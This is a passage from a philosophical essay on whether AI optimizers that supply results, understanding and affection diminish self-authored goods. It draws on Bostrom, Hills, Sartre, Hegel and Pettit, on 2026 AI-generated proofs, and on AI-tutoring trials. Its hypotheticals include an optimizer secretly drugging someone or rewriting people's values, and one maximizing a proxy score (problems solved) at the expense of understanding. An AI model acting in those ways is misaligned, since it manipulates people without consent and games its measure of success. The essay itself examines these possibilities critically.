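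Silverstein also has an argument that doesn't depend on where our attitudes come from. Like Wall, he points out that a life can be less admirable without being worse for the person living it. This may be true of a life in which others supply the results. Griffin insisted that he preferred contact with reality because it would make his life better for him, but Silverstein notes that Griffin gives no argument for this.

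Stricter comparisons give the hedonist some support. Suppose two people have identical experiences from birth to death, but only one really does what she seems to be doing. Bramble finds the claim that these two lives go equally well much more intuitive than the claim that someone halfway through life would do best to plug into the experience machine. Survey answers also depend heavily on how researchers describe the machine, according to *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*.

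However, someone who says that a supplied life lacks only some value other than well-being still accepts that it lacks something. An optimizer that maximized only well-being could then destroy that other value everywhere without lowering its score.

The Uehiro Centre also asks whether anybody would want a life of achievement that they did not enjoy at all, and few people would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a compromise on which goods like achievement benefit people only when they also bring pleasure or satisfy a desire. Bramble objects that on such a view, someone who had both fame and pleasure could lose the fame without noticing and be worse off. But anyone who thinks achievement matters in itself already accepts that people can be worse off without noticing.

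### How much they weigh

Someone who thinks achievement is good in itself may still think it counts for little when anything serious is at stake. Suppose 500 researchers will find a cure in ten years for a disease that kills 10,000 people a year, and a machine could supply the same cure today. If the researchers refuse it so that they can make the discovery themselves, 100,000 people will die. To justify this, each researcher's share in the discovery would have to be worth 200 lives, which is absurd.

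The researchers would get the achievement of finding the cure, but the patients would suffer for it. The Uehiro Centre suggests that what matters may be how well the history of the world goes, not which of us does what. That is very plausible for the patients, who want to recover and have no reason to care who finds the cure.

Delaying powerful AI would raise a similar problem. In the interview *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity's 'Big Retirement'*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that developing AI would probably raise the life expectancy of people now alive, even if doing so is quite risky. If he is right, delaying AI merely to keep more discoveries for human scientists would do much of its harm to people who are already old or ill.

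But the cure example doesn't show that achievement is a minor good. We also wouldn't let 100,000 people die to give 500 others a lifetime of wonderful concerts, and nobody concludes that pleasure is a minor good. A better test has the same person bear the harm and get the benefit. Suppose a machine could fix a woman's stiff knee today, but she would like to work out a cure herself, which will take a month. The longer she is willing to limp, the more finding the cure herself seems to be worth to her.

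People do put up with hardship to achieve things, as climbers do with cold and danger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone wondering whether, for their own well-being alone, a significant achievement would be worth several years of considerable discomfort. They would hardly need to think about it if achievement counted for almost nothing. But a hedonist can say the person is weighing the discomfort against the pleasure of succeeding, so this evidence will only persuade someone who already thinks achievement has some value of its own.

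The Uehiro Centre gives two more reasons to doubt the importance of achievement. Personal achievements can seem insignificant from the perspective of eternity, in a way that enjoyment does not. And if all our actions result from blind causes, perhaps nobody can take credit for them. But a climb can be good for the climber even if it is insignificant from that perspective. And even if she isn't ultimately responsible for her determination, she has still done something that someone who took the lift has not.

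The small-weight view causes more trouble when an optimizer applies it repeatedly. Suppose a woman has ten demanding projects. Each time the optimizer takes one over, she loses 1 point because she no longer does it herself and gains 3 from the better result. At these figures, the optimizer will take over all ten and record a net gain of 20. But her last project is probably worth more to her than the others, because without it she would have nothing difficult left to do. If she loses 40 points instead of 1 when the optimizer takes over that project, she ends up 19 points worse off overall, compared with 18 points better off if it had stopped at nine.

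### Whether other goods can make up for the loss

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what life would be like if technology had solved all our practical problems. He calls this condition "post-instrumental" because nobody would need human effort for any practical purpose. People could also change their own nature as they pleased.

In a review of *Deep Utopia*, Chace explains Bostrom's distinction between shallow and deep redundancy. In shallow redundancy, machines do all paid work better and more cheaply than people. A few jobs might survive for a while, for example because customers want a conscious being to do them. Everyone else could still be creative, have fun and do unpaid work they enjoy. Hammerton (2024), another reviewer, reports that Bostrom considers this a relatively superficial problem, which could be solved by a culture that taught people to use their leisure well.

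In deep redundancy, even pastimes seem pointless. You don't need to exercise if tiny robots can condition your body while you sleep, or to study if a machine can edit new knowledge into your brain. Robots might even be better than parents at raising their children.

But these examples only apply to activities that people pursue for results someone else could supply. A woman who wants to have climbed a mountain still has to climb it, even if she no longer needs to exercise to get fit. If self-authored goods have value of their own, they give people a reason to do difficult things even in Bostrom's utopia. Sceptics who deny this value therefore make the problem of purpose harder to solve.

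Bostrom suggests that other goods, such as extraordinary experience, could make up for a lack of purpose. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* imagines a walk in the woods that combines the joy of a first child's birth with the excitement Einstein felt when he first glimpsed relativity. Technology could also add an overwhelming feeling that life is meaningful. Hammerton notes that such lives need not be passive, since AI could design challenges for people.

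According to Chace, Bostrom accepts that people in his utopia could abolish boredom but not boringness. His example is Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who has rewired his brain to delight in carving chair legs and has carved hundreds of thousands of them. Peer is never bored, but his life is very boring. He does all the carving himself, so the example also shows that doing something oneself doesn't make it worthwhile.

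Bostrom also suggests that people could love and appreciate what is good. He considers the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory that a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces value. People whose efforts were redundant could not meet this condition. But they could still be virtuous and love the good things around them, and they would have more good things to love than we do. Bostrom asks why that wouldn't be enough, and develops his own theory of meaning on which it can be.

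Appreciation appears to be a self-authored good too, so Bostrom partly replaces one such good with another and concedes less to the sceptic than it might seem. A machine can write a string quartet, and perhaps even give a listener the taste to appreciate it, but it can't appreciate the quartet for her.

Hammerton objects that we can't say whether rich experiences would compensate for a lack of meaning until we have an account of how the different goods in a life weigh against one another. The following table uses invented scores to show why. An ordinary life has 5 units of pleasure and 5 of purpose, while each utopian life has 500 units of pleasure but little or no purpose.

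| How the goods combine | Ordinary life | Utopian life with no purpose | Utopian life with 1 unit of purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add them | 10 | 500 | 501 |
| Multiply them | 25 | 0 | 500 |
| Count only the lower score | 5 | 0 | 1 |

If we add the goods, enough pleasure makes up for having no purpose at all. If we multiply them, no amount of pleasure can make up for that, but a little purpose makes the utopian life far better than the ordinary one. If only the lower score counts, the ordinary life is best. Making the experiences even more wonderful wouldn't settle which method is right.

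T. M. Scanlon doubts that people think about their lives in terms of compensation at all. He says that giving up comfort now for future health feels like a sacrifice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that going to the dentist feels more like weighing present pain against future pain, and that people also weigh different goods, such as a well-paid job against living near their friends. This shows that people accept some losses in exchange for gains, but someone who takes the job expects to see her friends less, not to give up friendship for ever.

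Some losses may be too great for any amount of a lesser good to make up for. The same encyclopedia describes a soul choosing between eighty years as a human and a life of any length as an oyster that feels only faint pleasure. Many people would choose the human life however long the oyster lived. Bostrom can reply that he is offering intense experiences that fully engage the mind, but the example still counts against comparing lives by simply adding up the goods in each.

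Even if compensation is possible, it justifies taking away a good only when people can't have both. The patients can't have the cure now if they have to wait for the researchers to find it. But a woman who loves climbing can have wonderful music too, so an optimizer can't justify taking climbing away from her by giving her the music.

Perhaps people would lose less than Bostrom fears. Astral Codex Ten points out that most of us don't make a unique contribution to the world now, and are just getting by. But most people are needed by somebody, such as a child or a customer, and under deep redundancy they would no longer be.

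Robin Hanson, on his blog Overcoming Bias, doubts that people in such a future would share Bostrom's values. He thinks the book reflects the concerns of academics in rich Western societies, and notes that other cultures have cared more about honour or having many descendants. If he is right, the weight we give these goods may not suit our descendants, and some of them may not miss the goods they lack. But an optimizer could also stop people from missing a good by changing what they want, as it did with the woman who came to love puzzles. People should be able to judge any offer to make up for a loss before the optimizer changes their values.

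## Understanding earned and answers received

To judge such an offer, a person would have to understand it and not just trust the optimizer that it was fair. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone else can supply that understanding. If nobody can, an optimizer that answers every question may leave people knowing a great deal but understanding very little. Otherwise, understanding differs from an achievement such as a climb, because a good enough teacher could provide it.

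### Knowing that, knowing why and using the reasons

The climber whose guide made every decision knew that it was safer to cross the glacier before dawn, because he had told her so. If he adds that the snow bridges over the crevasses freeze hard at night and soften in the sun, she also knows why it is safer. But she may still not know what to do after a night that was too warm for the snow to freeze. Many philosophers would say she understands the reason only if she can apply it to a new case like this one, and see that the bridges will be weak even at dawn.

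In *Understanding Why* (2016), Alison Hills treats understanding as a kind of know-how. Someone who understands why something is so has correct beliefs about it and the reason for it, along with six abilities. The table applies these abilities to the glacier.

| Ability | On the glacier |
|---|---|
| Follow somebody else's explanation | She follows the guide's account of the snow bridges |
| Explain the matter in her own words | She explains it to a friend without repeating the guide's sentences |
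| Draw the conclusion from the reason | From the fact that the bridges soften in the sun, she concludes that it is safer to cross before dawn |
| Draw a similar conclusion from a similar reason | Told that a slope gets the sun first, she concludes that its snow will soften early |
| Give the reason for the conclusion | Asked why climbers set out at two in the morning, she gives the right reason |
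| Give a similar reason for a similar conclusion | Told that another slope stays firm until the afternoon, she suggests that it lies in shade all morning |

Hills says that a person with these abilities has the connection between reason and conclusion under her control. Someone who has only memorized the guide's sentence can answer only one question about the glacier. The abilities come in degrees, so there is no sharp line between knowing why and understanding.

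### Understanding as an achievement

Duncan Pritchard, in his part of *The Nature and Value of Knowledge* (2010), imagines a house that burns down because of faulty wiring. A father tells his small child that the wiring caused the fire. The child knows why the house burned down but does not understand why, because he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire.

Pritchard defines an achievement as a success that is due to the person's own ability. Knowledge need not be an achievement. A visitor who gets off a train in a strange city and asks the way to a landmark learns where it is, but most of the credit belongs to the person who told her. Understanding is different, he argues, because a person has to fit the information together with other things she knows herself. The valuable kind of achievement, he adds, must either overcome a significant obstacle or use a significant level of ability.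 This is looser than Bradford's demand for intense effort, since an expert who understands something at once can still be using great ability.

Pritchard thinks achievements of this kind are good in themselves, which would explain why understanding is worth more than knowledge. According to *Social Epistemology and the Acquisition of Understanding*, a similar view about understanding whole subjects is increasingly common.

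But some understanding takes hardly any ability. If a neighbour says the bakery is shut because the baker has flu, most people immediately understand why it is shut. Pritchard has to say either that this is not really understanding or that it lacks the special value. His own cases include an adult who asks a fire officer about the fire, hears that the wiring was faulty, and does come to understand. The officer might have used the same words as the child's father, but the adult already knew more about wiring.

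### Whether an explanation can hand it over

In *Epistemic Authority and the Transmission of Understanding*, Malfatti and Findl describe the standard view that a speaker can make understanding easier to reach but cannot transmit it. Linda Zagzebski (2008) says that a good teacher can at most recreate the conditions that produce understanding and hope that the student acquires it.

*Can Testimony Transmit Understanding?* (Malfatti, 2020) examines one argument for the standard view, that gaining understanding takes more mental effort than gaining knowledge. That is often true, but effort does not distinguish the two. Learning a hundred phone numbers is hard work and yields only knowledge, and the news about the baker yields understanding with no work. Even to gain knowledge, listeners must take in the sentence and decide whether to trust the speaker.

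Greco raises another difficulty for the standard view. On a traditional account going back to Aristotle, to understand something is to know its causes. Nearly everyone accepts that people can pass on knowledge by telling each other things, so it would be puzzling if they couldn't pass on knowledge of causes. A defender of the standard view can point to the child, who knows the cause of the fire but doesn't understand it. The reply is that the child knows only one cause. If his father also explained how a worn wire heats up and what happens when it touches dry wood, the child would understand a good deal just from what his father told him.

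Walters (2025), in *Transmitting Understanding*, credits Boyd, Grimm and Malfatti with compelling examples of people gaining understanding by being told things. Walters suggests that understanding may spread much as culture does, with learners imitating first and checking critically later. This fits how children learn long division. They copy the method, and years later some of them see why it works.

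Malfatti and Findl conclude that a speaker can transmit understanding, but under significantly different conditions from those for transmitting knowledge. The dispute is partly about the word "transmit". Both sides agree that the listener has to grasp the connection herself, and that a good explanation can get her to do so. For an optimizer, it matters more whether explanation works reliably than whether philosophers should call the result transmission.

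In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, a guest essay on Terence Tao's blog, the mathematician Cohn (2026) says that no teacher, tutor, book or video can give deep understanding to someone who only absorbs the material passively, and that learners have to question the ideas, explore them and rebuild them for themselves. This is probably true of humans, but it leaves open whether active work is part of deep understanding or only a cause of it. If it is only a cause, a better technology might replace it.

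### A perfect teacher and an edited brain

Suppose a machine could explain the glacier perfectly to anyone. It would start from what the climber already understood, choose examples that suited her, and detect as soon as she stopped following. In an hour she might learn what takes most climbers several seasons. The machine would have found the reasons for her, but she would still have to connect them herself by following the explanation and answering its questions.

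Bostrom imagines brain editing replacing study altogether, which would replace that thinking too. The woman goes to sleep knowing nothing about snow and wakes up with all six of Hills's abilities. On Hills's account she understands the glacier, because understanding depends on what she can do, not on how she became able to do it. Pritchard has to either deny that she understands or give up the claim that coming to understand is always an achievement.

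It is hard to deny that she understands the danger. She can explain it to a friend, predict that a snow bridge will be weak after a warm night, and correct the guide when he makes a mistake. Pritchard could say instead that the achievement lies in using the abilities. When she judges the snow and crosses safely, the judgement is hers wherever the ability came from. Similarly, someone who has used Nozick's transformation machine once must still climb the rock. This seems right, but it makes editing much less of a threat, because she can still achieve things by using what she understands.

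The woman still has a practical reason to want more than the edit, because an optimizer could install a false theory of snow that felt as convincing as a true one. She could check the theory by probing the bridges or working through the reasoning herself, but that is some of the work the edit was supposed to save. Until she checked, she would be relying on the machine, much as the guided climber relied on the guide.

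The rest of what "earned" means is mainly a fact about the past. A woman who worked out the glacier's behaviour over several seasons has achieved something that the edited woman has not. If this makes her life better, the extra value seems to belong to achievement, and a list that already includes achievement should not count it again under understanding. Fletcher had a similar worry about adding knowledge to a list. An optimizer could therefore list understanding the glacier, by whatever route, separately from having worked it out. It could teach her everything about car insurance and let her puzzle over the glacier if she wanted to.

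An edited person could presumably still have the moment of seeing why, the first time she went through the reasoning. Even if that moment is part of the good, then, editing need not deprive her of it. For a stronger objection, a critic would have to identify what she still lacks afterward, apart from a different past.

### What a machine proof gives a mathematician

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems produced important proofs much faster than people could absorb them. Fortnow (2026) reports in *Open No More* that on 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems in mathematics. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people had apparently understood almost none of them yet.

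Many of the year's best-known AI proofs come with a version for Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof against formal rules. A Lean proof is excellent evidence that a theorem is true, and in a sense it contains every reason why. But it can be too long for a person to read. In November, Anthropic's models proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed, in 17.4 million lines of Lean. A mathematician who read one line a second for eight hours a day would need 604 days to read them all. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, says that mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can explain, distil and reconstruct the ideas for themselves, a list close to Hills's, and that this will probably take years.

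Another proof from that month shows how far apart the levels can be. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that AI has proved VP ≠ VNP, which means roughly that there is no fast way to calculate the permanent, a quantity defined from a square table of numbers. Readers who trust the magazine now know that this is true. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, sketches why it is true. The proofs shorten or compress a calculation and finish with diagonalization, a classic technique for constructing something that differs from every item on a list. But he says he understands little of the proofs so far. He can't yet explain how they get round a known obstacle to such proofs, though he suspects there is an explanation. He knows something of why the theorem is true but doesn't yet have much control over the reasons.

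Reading every step of a proof may not be enough to understand it either. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow recalls that as a new graduate student in 1985 he spent many hours checking a manuscript by Johan Håstad. When he began presenting it to his adviser, Michael Sipser, Sipser stopped him and asked for the intuition instead of the details. Fortnow had none, so although he could follow each step, he apparently couldn't explain the idea. He says he really understood the result only years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof of it.

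Fortnow also admits that he gave up on fully understanding several famous human proofs and trusted their authors and readers instead. The gap between accepting a theorem and understanding it therefore exists even without machines, though machines have made it much wider.

Some of the current difficulty comes from bad writing. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz worked for years towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate solutions to certain problems. In messages that Aaronson quotes, she calls OpenAI's proof of it impossible to read without AI help. When she asked the model Astra what one central construction was for, it assembled an answer from claims scattered through the paper. In *Terence Tao Calls Big Tech's AI Math Proofs 'Toxic Waste'*, Faisal (2026) reports Tao's complaint that models produce answers without understanding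 and can't explain their proofs. Fortnow is more hopeful. He finds that Claude writes up proofs better than OpenAI's model does and that AI can help readers who get stuck.

These disagreements are about how good the explanations are now. A model can help someone understand a proof without understanding it, as a textbook does. Better explanations would remove much of what Moshkovitz and Tao object to, but not the work Cohn describes, although they might shorten it.

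Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They say that solving problems is only a tool and proxy for conceptual understanding, and that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts could destroy fertile ground for new ideas. Solving a famous problem used to be a good test because people could seldom do it without finding new methods, which others then spent years simplifying until students could learn them. An optimizer that scores itself by the number of problems solved can pass the test without the simplifying. This is like rewarding a climber for reaching the summit when what matters is the climb, except that the simplifying could still be done later.

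*A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026) shows what happens when people do that part. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight (for example, length) that connects every point in a network. The paper gives a method that finds one without using randomness, in a number of steps proportional to the size of the network. Computer scientists had looked for such a method for decades. The best earlier method that used no randomness was very slightly slower.

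In a statement that Aaronson quotes, they say that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They verified the argument carefully, then simplified and clarified it. Verifying a proof requires following it, simplifying it usually requires seeing which steps are essential, and clarifying it requires putting it in one's own words. By the time they published, they had probably acquired most of the abilities on Hills's list, although the AI had found the approach.

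Their paper therefore supports the view that people can receive an answer first and earn the understanding afterwards. They missed the achievement of discovery but still had demanding work to do. The evidence is limited because it comes from their own short account, and nobody has tested whether they can use the ideas on other problems as well as if they had discovered them themselves. They could also already check research in the field, whereas a student who had let AI do all her exercises might be unable to use the same proof.

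The work can be shared more evenly. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026), a paper from the same month on a related problem, states that its authors developed the ideas behind two main theorems through discussions with an OpenAI model. It does not specify who suggested what, so it is hard to know how much the authors discovered themselves.

Mathematicians do not seem to think that understanding is spoiled by coming from someone else. Cohn tried for many years to solve a problem that Maryna Viazovska then solved. He would have liked to solve it himself, but he calls her solution a clear gain for everyone, including him, because of what it helped people understand. He says it would be unreasonable to hope that nobody solves a problem if you can't. His remarks suggest that he values discovery and understanding separately, and that a good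 explanation can give him the understanding but not the discovery.

### Experiments on learning with AI

The computer scientist Noam Nisan told Fortnow that a badly written proof can lead to better understanding, because readers have to work out the details. Fortnow replies "perhaps", but says this is no excuse for writing badly. Researchers have tested whether certain kinds of help make people learn less, in studies of pupils and programmers.

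*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) reports a trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, and the pupils practised on problems and then took an exam on their own. The researchers randomly assigned classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some pupils had only their books and notes. Others could use a plain chatbot built on GPT-4. A third group had a tutor built on the same model but instructed to give hints rather than full answers. Teachers had also supplied the tutor with correct solutions and common mistakes.

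During practice, pupils with the plain chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than those with only books, and pupils with the tutor scored 127 per cent higher. In the exam, when nobody had AI, the plain chatbot's users scored 17 per cent lower than the pupils who had used books, while the tutor's users scored about the same as that group. Many of the plain chatbot's users had just asked it for the answer, and they did not realize that they had learned less.

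The comparison between the two chatbots does not isolate the effect of hints, because only the tutor had the correct solutions. The plain chatbot got about half of the problems wrong. A current model would make far fewer mistakes, but pupils who copy its answers may think no harder just because the answers are correct. The tutor did not lower exam scores, but it did not raise them either, which is a modest result given that it more than doubled practice scores.

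Other trials have found that AI tutors can teach. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) reports a study of 194 physics students at Harvard. Each student learned one topic from an AI tutor at home and another in a class built around solving problems together. The tutor led them through the material a step at a time instead of giving whole solutions. The median gain was more than twice as large with the tutor, and they typically spent less time. The tests came soon after the lessons, so they do not show how long the advantage lasted.

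Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi (2025) measured something closer to using reasons in new cases. In their trial, 165 pupils at British secondary schools got help by text message when they made a mistake in mathematics. Some chatted with a human tutor and others with the AI model LearnLM, whose messages a human tutor checked before sending. On new problems from the next topic, LearnLM's pupils succeeded 66.2 per cent of the time and the human tutors' pupils 60.7 per cent. The trial was small and exploratory, and humans supervised LearnLM throughout, so it is weak evidence about pupils who use an AI tutor unsupervised.

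Adults who are trying to get a job done may use AI differently. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers, mostly early in their careers, to complete tasks with a software library they had not used before. Half could use an AI assistant that was able to write the whole solution. Those with the assistant were not significantly faster, and on a quiz straight afterwards they averaged 50 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for those without it. Among those who used it, programmers who asked for explanations tended to do better than those who had it write the code. But they chose how to use it, so the more curious programmers may have learned more anyway.

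The trials suggest that in learning, as in climbing with a guide, the amount of help matters less than what the person still has to do themselves. They also support a version of Cohn's claim, since people who take a finished answer often don't learn how to produce one. None of the trials tested a perfect teacher, and none followed learners for the years it takes to master a subject.

### Equal understanding by different routes

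These experiments can't show that earned understanding is worth more than understanding someone else supplied. They mostly compare people who ended up with different amounts of skill. If the plain chatbot's users did worse on the exam, they understood less, and everyone who values understanding can agree they lost something. The dispute is about people who understand equally well and differ only in how they got there.

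Bastani and colleagues came close to producing such people by accident. Pupils who used books and pupils who used the hint-giving tutor scored about the same on the exam. Perhaps the book group's understanding was worth more because they had less help, but the scores are not evidence of that, and neither would be the scores from a larger trial with the same exam.

The usefulness of understanding doesn't settle the matter either. Edge's *Learning By Thinking* argues that explaining past events is worth the effort because it helps people predict and influence later ones. Cohn argues that people who lack understanding can't work out which questions to ask. These are good reasons for people to want understanding, whether or not they have earned it. But a very capable optimizer might also make the predictions and choose the questions, and then understanding would be worth keeping only if it had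 some value of its own.

A better experiment would bring two groups to the same level on all six of Hills's abilities, one by letting them work things out and the other by explaining everything. The researchers would test both groups on unfamiliar problems a year or more later. If the group that worked things out did better, the first tests would have failed to measure some part of understanding, and an optimizer would have a reason to explain less. A similar study of mathematicians could test whether people who learn a field mainly from AI proofs later ask questions as fruitful as those of people who learned it by proving things.

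If the two groups remained equal however long the researchers followed them, only their histories would differ. To judge whether that history makes one life better, we would need to compare two lives, like Hooker's pair, that differed only in who had done the working out. Someone who still preferred the life with more working out would have a reason to put achievement on the list, but no reason to deny that the other person understood.

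## Love and recognition that depend on other people's free responses

Love and recognition lie partly in someone else, whereas a climber's understanding of a glacier is in her own head, however she came to it. Suppose Anna wants Ben to love her. She can be kind, funny and patient, but she gets what she wants only if Ben responds. Love is therefore a free-response good, one that counts as realized only if another person gives it freely.

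### Steering someone else

An optimizer that wants Anna to climb a mountain can train her, and she can agree to the training. But if it wants to guarantee that Ben will love her, training her is not enough, since he may still prefer somebody else. The optimizer has to control Ben, and love that he can't withhold may no longer be what Anna wanted. Her consent doesn't solve the problem either, because she has no right to agree to this control on Ben's behalf.

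The optimizer is much more likely to find Anna love if it doesn't have to come from Ben. Suppose Anna could be happy with many different people, and each has a 10 per cent chance of falling in love with her if they meet. If their responses are independent, twenty introductions give her an 88 per cent chance that at least one person will fall in love with her (1 − 0.9²⁰), and forty-four give her a 99 per cent chance, without anyone steering a particular person into it. This works only until Anna loves Ben, because the other forty-three people are then no substitute for him.

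### Automatons, slaves and a man called Ernest

In *Being and Nothingness*, Sartre (1943) contrasts a lover with a tyrant. The tyrant is content with fear. If he courts his subjects' love for political reasons, he will stop as soon as he finds an easier way to enslave them. The lover does not want to own an automaton or receive a "passion which flows forth mechanically". Sartre says that we could humiliate him just by persuading him that psychological causes determined the other person's passion. An optimizer with "affection received" among its goals would behave like the tyrant, since it would use whichever method produced affection with the least effort.

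But the lover also wants to be sure of the other person. According to a critic in the literary journal *Arachne*, he wants love from someone free, yet demands that this freedom "be no longer free". *Tristan cousu de fil blond* (d'Apollonia 1983) quotes a sentence in which Sartre puts the wish more gently. He says we want a freedom that plays at being determined and gets caught up in its own game, rather than a passion determined by causes or a freedom out of our reach. Simone de Beauvoir was more hopeful about love between equals, which she founded on the "reciprocal recognition of two freedoms" (quoted in Philosophy Break). If Sartre is right about what lovers want, an optimizer can't supply all of it, because guaranteeing the other person's love would take away their freedom.

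In the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), G. W. F. Hegel argues that recognition counts only if it comes from someone whose judgement one recognizes in turn. He describes two people who fight because each wants the other's recognition. The loser submits to save his life and becomes a slave. The master now has someone who always defers to him, but he regards the slave as little more than a tool, so the deference is worth very little to him. Suppose a novelist wants people to admire her book. An optimizer could buy her ten thousand glowing reviews, but these would not give her the admiration she wants. It could instead get the book to a critic she respects, who might hate it. It could also teach more people to read well, so that more readers' praise would be worth having.

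In *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that someone who loves you not only cares for you in the actual circumstances but would also do so in a range of others, including some where it was less convenient. In Oscar Wilde's comedy *The Importance of Being Earnest*, Gwendolen is devoted to Jack, who has told her that his name is Ernest, and she says she could only love a man with that name. However kindly she treats him, Jack has reason to worry that she would stop loving him if she learned his real name.

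Pettit's condition is a problem for an optimizer that measures its success by counting kind acts, since two people could receive the same kindness when only one of them is loved in a way that would survive a change of name. The condition also seems to conflict with Sartre's, because if reliability were all that mattered, the best partner would be one who couldn't stop caring. Pettit can reply that the care has to come from the partner's own attachment. If an optimizer secretly revived Ben's affection whenever it faded, Anna could rely on the optimizer but not on Ben.

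### From an introduction to a being built to love

An optimizer could bring about love in various ways, from arranging a dinner invitation to manufacturing the lover. The table applies the three views to five of these ways.

| What the optimizer does | Sartre | Hegel | Pettit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduces Anna to Ben | No objection | No objection | No objection |
| Picks Ben after predicting perfectly that he will love her | Would deny that such a prediction is possible | No objection | No objection if his love would last through changes |
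| Gives the couple a drug, at their request, that strengthens their bond | Objects to the extent that the drug sustains the love | No objection while each can still judge the other | May approve, because their love becomes more reliable |
| Gives Ben a drug that makes him love her | Objects | Objects if the drug has replaced his judgement | Objects if his care depends on further doses |
| Builds a being to love her | Objects | Objects unless it can judge her and she treats it as an equal | Objects unless the care comes from its own attachment |

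The introduction is easy to accept. The optimizer has affected what happens, but so does any friend who seats two people together at dinner.

The perfect matchmaker doesn't make Ben love Anna by predicting that he will. He would have felt the same if they had met by chance on a train. The case seems more worrying because the result is certain once the matchmaker has chosen him. But if his feelings were predictable, they were already predictable before anyone made the prediction, and the same is presumably true of most happy couples.

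Matchmakers can do more than choose, however. One might wait for an evening when Ben is lonely and supply Anna with jokes he will like. The more it does this, the more he responds to the staging rather than to her. Another might arrange a holiday if dinner fails, then something more drastic, until he gives in. Even if dinner works, Ben is in the same position as the climber whom a hidden machine would have carried to the summit if she had sat down. The important difference between matchmakers is whether they would have accepted a refusal.

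In *Love Drugs* (2020), Brian Earp and Julian Savulescu argue that couples could reasonably choose to take drugs such as MDMA, together with counselling, to strengthen a relationship they value. Suppose Ben's feelings for his partner, Anna, have faded after fifteen years and two children, and he wishes they hadn't. If he takes the drug for that reason, he does it for Anna. He does nothing for her if an optimizer slips the same dose into his tea, and the chemistry can't explain this difference because it is identical in both cases.

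Sartre's lover would still be uneasy, because no pledge or vow is enough for him, according to HuffPost's *Sartre on Love, Sexual Desire and Relationships*. He might suspect that Ben was staying out of mere resolve. But many people in long marriages would say that resolve is a large part of love.

The potion in the legend of Tristan and Isolde is a drug that creates love from nothing, and Sartre calls the couple "less interesting" if a potion explains their passion. Consent makes this case better too. If Ben admired Anna, thought they would suit each other and took the potion in the hope of loving her, he would at least have chosen her. But if the potion would have made him adore whoever was in the room, his adoration has little to do with her. The strengthening drug is easier to accept partly because, in that case, Ben has known Anna for fifteen years and has plenty to respond to.

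If the optimizer secretly gives him the potion, it plants a value in him, as it did when it made a climber love jigsaw puzzles. It wrongs him in a further way by changing him for somebody else's benefit.

In *Interpersonal Entanglement* (2009), Yudkowsky objects to romantic partners made to order, mainly nonsentient ones, which have no experiences. He says that romance may be the most complicated thing people do. Lovers smile when the other smiles and wince when the other winces, so each becomes entangled with another mind. If people got the same pleasure from something with no mind, he argues, human life would become simpler and poorer. One commenter replied that a designed partner needn't be simple, just as a chess program can be a more interesting opponent than a person. That answers the worry about complexity, but not the wish for a partner who has experiences. In *Free to Optimize*,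 Yudkowsky says that we may want a love affair with "a fellow sentient", not with a puppet that we wrongly believe to be one.

He does not object to all interference with desire. He thinks men and women are often not what the other would most prefer, and guesses that a few psychological nudges to both could remove 90 per cent of the needless frustration for much of the population, though he gives no evidence for the figure. He wants to keep the interest of loving someone who isn't tailored to one's desires, so he might accept a small change to everybody but not remaking Ben to suit Anna. He also admits that he can't show why people who don't share his preference should be bound by it.

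Beings that can feel raise separate objections, which Yudkowsky sets aside. One is that it may be unfair to create someone to love somebody else, and another is that such a being's love would not be free. But people bred dogs to be attached to humans, and a two-year-old has little choice about loving her mother. Few owners or parents think this affection is fake. So either these kinds of love are not free-response goods, or "freely" has to mean something weaker than Sartre meant. Perhaps it is enough that the dog is responding to the owner who feeds and walks it.

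Fewer kinds of beings can give recognition than can give love. A novelist won't take her dog's devotion, however great, as a sign that she writes well. Hegel's condition is therefore more convincing for recognition than for love, and an optimizer has fewer ways to help someone who wants recognition than someone who wants love.

### Replies labelled human or AI

Researchers can't easily run experiments on love, but they can study a much smaller response, a sympathetic reply to someone's troubles. Language models write such replies well, so experimenters can vary who wrote a reply independently of who the recipient thinks wrote it.

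In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) gave participants a message from an AI or an untrained person and sometimes mislabelled its source. AI messages made participants feel more heard, but believing that a message came from AI made them feel less heard. According to a press release from the researchers' university (USC, 2024), the two effects were similar in size and essentially cancelled out. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* (2025) found the same two effects for answers to medical questions. Participants rated chatbot answers as more empathetic than physicians' answers, and they rated any answer as more empathetic when they believed a physician had written it. They gave the highest ratings to chatbot answers labelled as a physician's.

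Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 participants, in which an AI wrote all the replies. In the first study, people described a recent emotional experience, then waited 60 seconds for a reply that they were told came from either an AI or another participant. Those who believed another participant had written the reply rated it as more empathic, by 0.34 standard deviations (*d* = 0.34). If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the "human" group would give a higher rating than one from the "AI" group about 60 per cent of the time.

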